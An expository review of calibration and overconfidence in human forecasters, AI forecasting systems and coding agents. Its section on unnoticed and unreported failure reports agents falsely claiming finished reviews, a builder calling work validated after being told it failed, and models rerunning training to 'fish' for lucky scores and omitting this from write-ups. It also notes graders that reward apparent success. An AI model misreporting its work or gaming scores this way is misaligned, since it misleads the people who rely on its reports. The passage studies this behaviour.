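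Some hedgehogs defended their record by saying they had knowingly accepted false alarms to avoid missing a great upheaval, and others said their predictions had merely come too early. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for such arguments, which narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but didn't close it. Even the foxes did worse than the statistical models.

### Rain and bridge

Weather forecasters do much better. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe them as quite well calibrated, unlike almost everyone else in their 1976 review. The idea of attaching numbers to weather forecasts goes back at least to 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed it. American forecasters have given the public a probability of rain since the 1960s.

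Weather forecasters give a 10 percent chance of rain on some days and 80 percent on others, and it rains about as often as they predict. Their good calibration therefore doesn't come from quoting the average chance of rain every morning.

In bridge, the players first bid, and the winning side commits to taking a certain number of tricks. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked expert and amateur players, before they played each hand, for the probability that this side would succeed. The experts' probabilities matched the actual success rates almost exactly, while the amateurs were overconfident.

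Both groups repeatedly make the same kind of judgment and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster can compare today's clouds with those on hundreds of similar days and apply what she learns from one day's error to the next. Because the result is clear within hours, she also can't easily claim that she was right but early. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, judged one-off events years ahead, and in their ordinary work nobody asked them for a number that could be checked. The finance chiefs who set their ranges too narrow did get a clear result, but only a year later and for a single number.

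Keren's amateurs show that the setting isn't enough by itself for good calibration. They played the same game and saw their results just as quickly, but had less practice and skill. These comparisons also can't separate learning from selection, since people who judge their chances poorly may never become expert bridge players.

### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasts about politics can be well calibrated. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on hundreds of precisely worded questions, usually with deadlines months away. They updated their forecasts as news came in and received Brier scores. Each year, the project put the top 2 percent of them into teams of "superforecasters".

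Don Moore and colleagues analysed three years of these forecasts in 2017. Across all participants, confidence exceeded accuracy by only about three percentage points, and most of the excess came from the most confident forecasts. As deadlines approached, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. The superforecasters were even better calibrated.

The project differed from Tetlock's earlier study in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Its forecasts covered shorter periods, its forecasters volunteered to be scored, and some had training (the evidence on training as a remedy is discussed later). But both studies asked for political forecasts, so the earlier experts' overconfidence was not an inevitable result of forecasting politics.

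### Why an average is too cautious

Organisations that use many forecasters usually combine their answers, and this creates the opposite error. Suppose an event is as likely as not, and two forecasters each have one independent clue, which is right 70 percent of the time. Each honestly says 70 percent when her clue points to yes and 30 percent when it points to no. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is not:

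| The two clues | Average forecast (%) | How often the event happens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both point to yes | 70 | 84 |
| They disagree | 50 | 50 |
| Both point to no | 30 | 16 |

Two independent clues are stronger evidence than one, but averaging treats them as one. The usual remedy is to push the average away from 50 percent, which forecasters call extremising. It raises the odds to a power d:

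new odds = (old odds)ᵈ

Here the right value of d is 2, which turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or 84 percent. If both forecasters had read the same newspaper and had no other information, the right value would be 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The correction therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

A second reason is that the probability scale ends at 0 and 100 percent, which also contributes to the hard-easy effect. When the right answer is near 100 percent, careless errors are mostly too low, so they pull the average towards the middle. Taking the median removes most of this problem but doesn't fix the first one.

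Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reanalysed human forecasts on 498 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark in *AIA Forecaster*. The median forecast of about 49 members of the public had a Brier score of 0.145, against 0.159 for their mean (lower is better). Superforecasters had smaller errors, and their median and mean were almost equally accurate, at 0.111 and 0.112. Extremising, which moves forecasts away from 50 percent, improved even the superforecasters' median, and the best value of d was 1.72. On these questions, when the superforecasters' median was 70 percent, a forecast of about 81 percent would have been better.

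Betting markets also combine many people's views. On the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract pays out if an event happens, and its price serves as a probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on the two exchanges and found that prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50 percent.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench asks AI systems about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a computer generates the others from databases, for example of share prices or armed conflicts. Epoch AI, a research group, describes its main score as running from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. The conversion is

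index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It reported that several systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. That system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models.

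In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059 (lower is better). Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The human evidence is also weak, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and only 57 of their market questions counted towards the score. The AI systems answer newer questions, so their scores can only be compared with the superforecasters' by estimating the relative difficulty of the two sets. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

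The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by putting the same live questions to both sides. It compares the ten best AI systems, or bots, as a team with a team of ten professional forecasters, and scores them by the probability each gave to what happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
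| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that this gap was far from significant (p = 0.935), though the same figures are also consistent with a true difference of six points in either direction. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

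*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in an open Metaculus competition that summer. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, and works with one of the AI forecasting companies. The evidence from both sites suggests that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions of this kind.

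### How much of this is the model

These systems search for news and combine many forecasts. Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater built one that searches repeatedly, runs ten forecasts and has another model check where they disagree. A language model given only the question does far worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions without any search. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, did the same with 300 questions from Kalshi.

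| Questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Comparison on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,502 from Polymarket | Claude Opus 4.1, no search | 0.183 | 0.216, always giving the base rate |
| 300 from Kalshi | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 0.227 | 0.240, always giving the base rate |
| 498 from ForecastBench | Bridgewater's system | 0.108 | 0.111, superforecasters' median |
| 1,610 on heavily traded markets | Bridgewater's system | 0.126 | 0.111, market price |
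| 64 on live markets | Bridgewater's system | 0.100 | 0.111, market price |

Scores from different rows aren't comparable, because some questions are much easier than others. The base rate is the share of questions in the set that resolved "yes", so a forecaster can match its score without reading any of them. The Claude models did slightly better than the base rate. In Li and colleagues' test, newer or more expensive Claude models did no better than the others, and the smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the base rate.

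On the live markets, Bridgewater's system scored 0.361 without search, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time. Averaging in weaker bots made the Metaculus team's forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals.

### Too extreme alone, too cautious together

Accuracy scores don't show which way a forecaster errs. Nel published the figures for a calibration curve, and combining neighbouring bins for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the following:

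| Probability stated (%) | Forecasts | Mean stated (%) | Happened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 68 | 10 | 19 |
| 20–40 | 73 | 30 | 34 |
| 40–60 | 70 | 50 | 34 |
| 60–80 | 53 | 69 | 64 |
| 80–100 | 36 | 91 | 69 |

Claude's forecasts were too extreme. Events happened more often than it predicted when it gave low probabilities, and less often when it gave high ones. Its mid-range probabilities were also too high.

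The other four models look much worse in the paper. GPT-5.2, for instance, seems to have been right only 34 percent of the time when it was over 90 percent sure. This is almost certainly a mistake in the analysis. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 percent only once in 300 questions. It had apparently stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the analysis scored a confident, correct "no" as a confident error. Another table in the paper, which compares the answers with the outcomes, shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong in 28 percent of the cases where it was over 90 percent sure.

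In the paper's mean confidence figures, 5 percent for "yes" counts as 95 percent for "no", so this confusion hardly affects them. By that measure, the five models were overconfident by 4.5 to 16 points, with Claude the lowest and GPT-5.2 at 15. However, the claim that four of the five did worse than the base rate isn't reliable.

Alur and colleagues report the opposite problem, that language models hedge towards 50 percent, for instance by giving 60 percent to an event that deserves 85. They suggest that training on human ratings causes this. Extremising the average of ten forecasts, with d set to √3, improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Without this step, the system would have trailed the superforecasters. The best value of d for the full system was 2.27, which turns 70 percent into 87, so the system was more cautious than the superforecasters' median. In the first Metaculus comparison,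 in 2024, the bots also stayed closer to 50 percent than the professionals, who were willing to go below 2 percent or above 90.

But an average of ten forecasts will tend to be too cautious even if no single one is. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same type of correction to single forecasts from GPT-5.1 with search, on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. It worsened the Brier score of 0.152 by 1.7 percent. It also made contradictions between related forecasts larger, which suggests that it was pushing them away from 50 percent. The original forecasts were evidently not too cautious.

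The studies used different models and questions, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging. But their results are consistent if single models' forecasts are roughly right or too extreme, especially without news, and hedging appears mainly when someone combines those forecasts. Anyone claiming that models generally hedge, or that they are overconfident about the future, would need to specify whether they mean single or combined forecasts.

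### Answers that leak into the test

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test models on past events and try to hide what came next, which is difficult when the models can use search engines. Alur and colleagues describe a system predicting whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. Its search for an analysis of the share price returned an article that reported the result, even though the search engine had been told to return only older pages. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 percent of their search results leaked this kind of information. Removing all suspicious results changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

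Some leaks are harder to spot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search restricted to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened that day. The ranking of the results therefore revealed the outcome, even though no single sentence did.

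The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that have already been settled, including one on whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. That question can only have been settled by 2026 if the company went bankrupt. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed. Writing questions from later news creates a similar bias, because a company that closed in 2024 gets little coverage in 2025, so question writers are unlikely to think of it.

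A model's training data can also contain the outcome it is asked to forecast. Li and colleagues describe questions settled from 30 June 2025 onwards as later than the training of all their Claude models, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the older models, so the overlap may not have helped it, but its result isn't a clean test of forecasting.

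Live tests avoid these leaks, but the mix of questions still affects the scores. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on 34 questions about geopolitics and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, although their overall scores were within 0.01 of each other. ForecastBench's computer-generated questions reward looking up data and calculating base rates, which software does very well. On market questions, a system that sees the current price can copy it. On 76 of these questions, Bridgewater's system scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it, while the price alone scored 0.097. Companies also keep entering new systems, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance, according to a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

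### Experts, weather forecasters or neither

Without search, language models' forecasts look much like those of Tetlock's experts. Events that Claude Opus 4.5 gave less than a 10 percent chance happened 19 percent of the time, and events it gave more than a 90 percent chance failed to happen 30 percent of the time. The second figure comes from only 20 forecasts, but both are close to the experts' 15 percent and "more than a quarter". The models, like the experts, had trouble beating a simple rule. But the models had no news from the preceding months, so their forecasts should have been more cautious than those of an expert who follows events every day.

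AI systems that use search and combine many forecasts look more like teams of superforecasters than like weather forecasters. Their combined forecasts are accurate but somewhat too cautious until someone extremises them, moving them closer to 0 or 100 percent. Weather forecasters learn from years of results how often events they give a 70 percent chance happen, whereas Bridgewater's system uses a fixed formula to adjust the final number. Companies can train models on settled questions, but a model that just answers a question doesn't learn how its forecast turned out.

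Separate forecasts from the same system can also contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that an event would happen and, in a separate run, that it would not. The two should add up to 100 percent, but judging by the error they reported, the total was typically off by about 22 points. A trained model that read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revised them together cut this error by 89 percent and improved the Brier score by 9 percent.

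The tests so far also favour questions that can be scored. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) names conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, that forecast can't be scored.

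## Judging one's own performance before and after a task

Someone who has just finished a quiz or repaired a program has some evidence of how well she did even before seeing the results, because she may remember where she hesitated or got stuck. If she uses that evidence, she should judge her performance more accurately after the task than she predicted it beforehand.

### What people learn by doing a task

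The students in Moore and Healy's study estimated their scores much more accurately after a quiz than before it. But they made their predictions without seeing the questions, so much of the improvement may have come from finding out how hard the quiz was.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of clues people use to judge their own performance. People can use features of the task, such as how hard a list of words looks, and the circumstances. Only those who have done the task can also use their experience of it, such as how easily an answer came to mind.

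Having done a task seems to help people tell their good answers from their bad ones. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, had people work on anagrams and then decide whether a suggested word was the solution. Confidence was related to accuracy whenever people rated it, but less closely when they rated it before deciding. *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* reports a similar difference in a visual detection task. Predictions made beforehand gave some indication of which people would do well, but only ratings made afterwards were significantly related to how each person's own performance varied.

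These results concern discrimination, not whether people overestimate their total scores.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University gave people and chatbots the same five tasks in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, July 2025). They collected the data between November 2023 and March 2025, each time using the best free versions of the chatbots.

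| Task | People | Models | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking winners of American football games, weekly | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard | 9 and 10 |
| Picking winners of nine Academy Awards | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 |
| Naming 20 quick sketches | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 |
| 22 trivia questions | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 |
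| 30 questions about an unnamed university | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 |

For the football games and the awards, participants estimated their total only once, after making their picks and before the events. People expected to get 58.7 percent of the games right and got 60.6 percent. ChatGPT's estimate was 67.1 percent and its score was 66.4 percent, while Bard's estimate was 65.7 percent and its score was 56.7 percent. Of the nine awards, people expected to get 4.3 right and got 3.7. ChatGPT's estimate was 5.8 and its score was 5.2, while Gemini's estimate and score both averaged 6.1. Small differences here mean little because each model had so few runs.

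In the other three tasks, participants predicted their score after a short practice round with feedback. They estimated it again at the end, without having seen the answers.

| Task | Who | Predicted | Actual | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (of 22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
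| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (of 30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would get ten of the 20 sketches right, averaged less than one, and then estimated its score at 14.4. The practice round should have shown it that it was bad at the task. If the five practice sketches were as hard for Gemini as the rest, it got all five wrong in about four runs out of five, and the researchers gave it the correct answers each time.

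Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn about their performance by doing a task and that models largely don't, with Haiku as a possible exception. They measured the average size of the error, regardless of direction. On the sketches, people's error fell from 2.95 before the task to 2.36 afterward, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Haiku's error fell in both of its tasks. Sonnet's fell on the trivia but rose on the university questions.

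Most of these results can be described more simply by the direction in which the estimates moved. People's estimates went down after all three tasks, while the models' went up in eight cases out of ten. Both exceptions were Haiku's. A model that always adds a point after finishing will seem to have learned something if its first estimate was too low, and to have got worse at judging itself if its first estimate was too high. This could be all that happened with Sonnet, which added about a point both times. The change moved its estimate closer to its true score on the trivia and past its true score on the university questions.

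People also had little to learn in two of the three tasks. The trivia and university questions each had two options, and people got about half of them right. Their scores varied slightly less than coin flips would, with a standard deviation of 2.2 on the trivia compared with 2.3 for coin flips. If most answers were guesses, remembering the task could not have helped participants judge how lucky they had been.

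That leaves the sketches, where people's average error fell by 0.59 although their average estimate fell by only 0.23. Lowering everyone's estimate by the same amount can't reduce the average error by more than that amount, so something else must have improved. The published statistics allow a further check, because

variance of (estimate − score) = variance of estimates + variance of scores − 2 × correlation × (standard deviation of estimates) × (standard deviation of scores)

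Solving this for the correlation between people's estimates and their scores gives about 0.30 before the game and 0.37 after it. People apparently learned only a little about how they had done.

ChatGPT overestimated its total on the sketches by 3.6, much as models overestimated their totals on the ten-question quizzes. This wasn't for lack of information about individual guesses, since its confidence separated right guesses from wrong ones almost as well as people's did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.79.

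### Agents before, during and after a coding task

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools, such as programs that edit files or run tests. They have more evidence about how well they did than someone taking a quiz without feedback, because the record of their work includes any failed tests and abandoned attempts.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. After every tool call, the agent stated the probability that it would eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident.

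At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would go on to solve than on those they would fail, so for a while it separated the two better than their initial confidence had. But confidence on the failures kept climbing, and discrimination ended up below its initial level. It recovered in several Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on the answer they had submitted. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

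In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks and asked a separate copy of the same model, the judge, to estimate the agent's chance of success. Before the work, the judge could read the problem and the existing code. During the work, it saw the agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the agent's changes to the code). The table shows the judge's average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

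| Agent and judge | Tasks solved (%) | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | +35 | +32 | +28 | +12 | +39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | +77 | +65 | +58 | +45 | +55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | +37 | +31 | +10 | −10 | +34 |

Confidence fell throughout the work and then jumped when the judge saw a finished patch. Claude's average estimate was 17 percent at the three-quarter mark and 61 percent at the end. Confidence fell almost as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the decline is weak evidence of growing awareness of failure. Claude's confidence dropped more on its successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on its failures. The prompts also differed, and the one used during the work told the judge to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

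Seeing the finished patch didn't help the judge tell success from failure either. AUROC was lower after the work than before it, falling from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. None of these drops is statistically significant, but people in the anagram experiment had improved. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the judge from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the judge gave the agent a 45 percent chance of success because it would need to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, the judge put the chance at 82 percent, but the patch failed.

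In the earlier study, Sonnet became more confident when it judged its own ongoing work, whereas here Claude Opus became less confident as it watched another copy work. Extra confidence in one's own work could explain the difference, but the studies also used different models, tasks and prompts.

The agents in both experiments weren't told how their previous tasks had turned out. Barkan and colleagues gave models this feedback in another test, where they offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. A job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. Even at the ninth offer, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50 percent. GPT-4.1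 hardly changed its decisions and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. They rose because it had become more cautious and could already spot the harder jobs, not because it had become better at telling which jobs it could do.

### Unnoticed failure and unreported failure

Agents normally describe their work in a written report, without giving a probability that it succeeded. If the report wrongly claims success, the agent may have missed the failure, or it may have noticed a problem and claimed success anyway. Better checking would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

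Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates that suggest models often fail without noticing. When GPT-5.2-Codex acted as a judge that had done none of the work, it gave the patches it reviewed an average 73 percent chance of success, but only 35 percent succeeded. The judge had no failure of its own to hide, so concealment is an unlikely explanation, though a general habit of giving positive assessments could contribute.

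Unnoticed failures also occur in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The same errors came back when the user restarted the server. The agent discovered the cause only after the user complained. Its code threw away every instruction for creating a table because each began with a comment.

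Agents doing research can misjudge their work in a less technical way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. One recurring problem was that the agents poorly judged what makes research publishable, and rerunning the code wouldn't reveal that.

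An agent's own record sometimes contradicts its report of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 68 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in 27 percent and admitted it in 20 percent.

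Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the planted faults, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed long, demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates may be much higher than in everyday work. They make no claim about whether the agents meant to deceive. An agent may have written its report without comparing its record of opened files with the list of files it was given.

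There is stronger evidence that an agent knowingly left a failure out of its report when it had been told about the failure directly. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the feedback they had received. One builder, Qwen3.6, reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated, with all its citations working. One round earlier, the evaluator had told it that no citations matched. Still, the builder could have overlooked the feedback or wrongly believed that it had fixed the problem.

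*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports more direct evidence from a test by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to invent a way of training language models. They had to match the gains from a recent method developed by people, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of those gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's produced no improvement.

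When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. This can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the baseline. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

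Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye consider the write-ups misleading by omission rather than directly untrue, and leave open whether the inflated scores came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. But the models had identified the problem with the reruns before they wrote the write-ups, so better awareness of it would not have been enough to make them accurate.

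Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. A grader that reads only the final report can't tell whether the work was done, and may score a confident report higher than one that admits a gap. Their experiment doesn't test this, but they cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, which made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI traced these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94 percent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

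Transcripts can reveal an unreported failure only if the agent wrote down what it had noticed. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) instead examined the internal activity of small open models. They placed a wrong intermediate result in a chain of arithmetic and trained a simple classifier to detect it from that activity. The classifier was almost perfect (AUROC above 0.98), while the models' stated confidence took only two values, which had indistinguishable error rates. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about an error that its stated confidence doesn't convey. But the same classifier was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, so the result isn't evidence that the models could predict their own failures.

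## One's own answer against someone else's

People and AI systems often have to judge their own answer when someone else has given a different one. For example, a doctor may hear a colleague give a different diagnosis, or a user may tell a chatbot that it is wrong. Deciding which answer to accept requires estimating both how likely one's own is to be right and how likely the other is.

### How far people move towards advice

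People usually revise their own answer too little when they hear someone else's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured the discount and its cost. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one from another student, and gave a final answer. Accurate final answers earned a bonus. The measure of influence is

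weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, her adviser says 1830, and she settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.27. That was also the average weight in the experiment, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised. Averaging the two dates would have given her 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct answer of 1869.

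Even so, the advice reduced the students' average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years. If two people's errors are independent and equally large, giving the advice a weight of w multiplies the typical error by

√((1 − w)² + w²)

If two people's answers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the other person's answer a weight of 0.27 reduces the typical error to 0.78 of what it was, and equal weights reduce it to 0.71. Even a small move toward the other answer therefore captures most of the benefit. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight would have been 0.44, compared with the students' 0.27. Raising every student's weight by 0.17 would have reduced the remaining error by only 3 to 6 percent, which wasn't statistically significant.

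People lose more accuracy by underweighting advice when they have several advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. With eight independent advisers, a total weight of 0.27 reduces the typical error by 26 percent, while weighting all nine opinions equally, including one's own, would reduce it by 67 percent.

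Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. He prefers this explanation to vanity because people who knew more discounted advice more. The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half gave it 0.33, as one would expect if people who know more can recall more reasons for their own view.

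People combine two estimates differently when one is their own. Soll and Mannes (2011) found in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's. Participants received the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases, so a lack of information about accuracy can't explain the difference. In separate studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people who took another person's perspective weighted the available opinions more equally and gave more accurate estimates.

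Discounting advice may make more sense outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits from a world where trusting the wrong adviser can do serious harm. The students' advisers had no reason to mislead them.

### The same answer with a different author

With a language model, researchers can change who appears to have given an answer without changing the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with six open instruction-tuned models and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. They placed an answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, so the models often judged answers that were presented as their own but that they would not have chosen.

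The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The table shows the average difference in percentage points for three measures of confidence.

| Questions | Models | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | Six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, four options | GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| MMLU, no options given | Six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
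| School mathematics | Six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions | Six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

The averages combine models with very different gaps. On the four-option questions, the gap in verbal labels was 2.5 points for the larger Llama model and 46 points for the larger Qwen model.

Yaniv's explanation for people doesn't fit this result. The models had no memory of reasons for an answer that the researchers had put in their turn, and the text of the answer was the same in both versions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat having given an answer as a sign that it is right. That would normally be reasonable, because a model's chosen answer is right more often than one picked at random, but here the model didn't choose the answer.

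The proposed remedy is to put a model's answer in the user's message before asking for confidence. On the four-option questions, this reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure, and brought the models closer to the calibration of their base versions. But only one option in four was correct, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. Even with the answer in the user's message, average confidence in an option was between 34 and 61 percent, when it should have been 25. The study doesn't report whether the change helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

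The closest human experiment gave a similar result. Lyon, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, asked 22 philosophy students and lecturers to give ranges for 30 quantities, such as the number of books a philosopher had published. Participants stated their confidence in their own ranges and then in someone else's. They were overconfident by 23.7 points about their own ranges and by 9.4 points about the other person's.

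Lyon and colleagues also cite experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler in which observers were more confident in an answer than the people who had produced it. Koehler's explanation is that producing an answer brings alternatives to mind, while an observer sees only the finished answer. The difference disappeared when both groups considered the same set of alternatives. In the swapping experiment, everyone had already thought about each question before judging another person's range, which may be why the result was the opposite.

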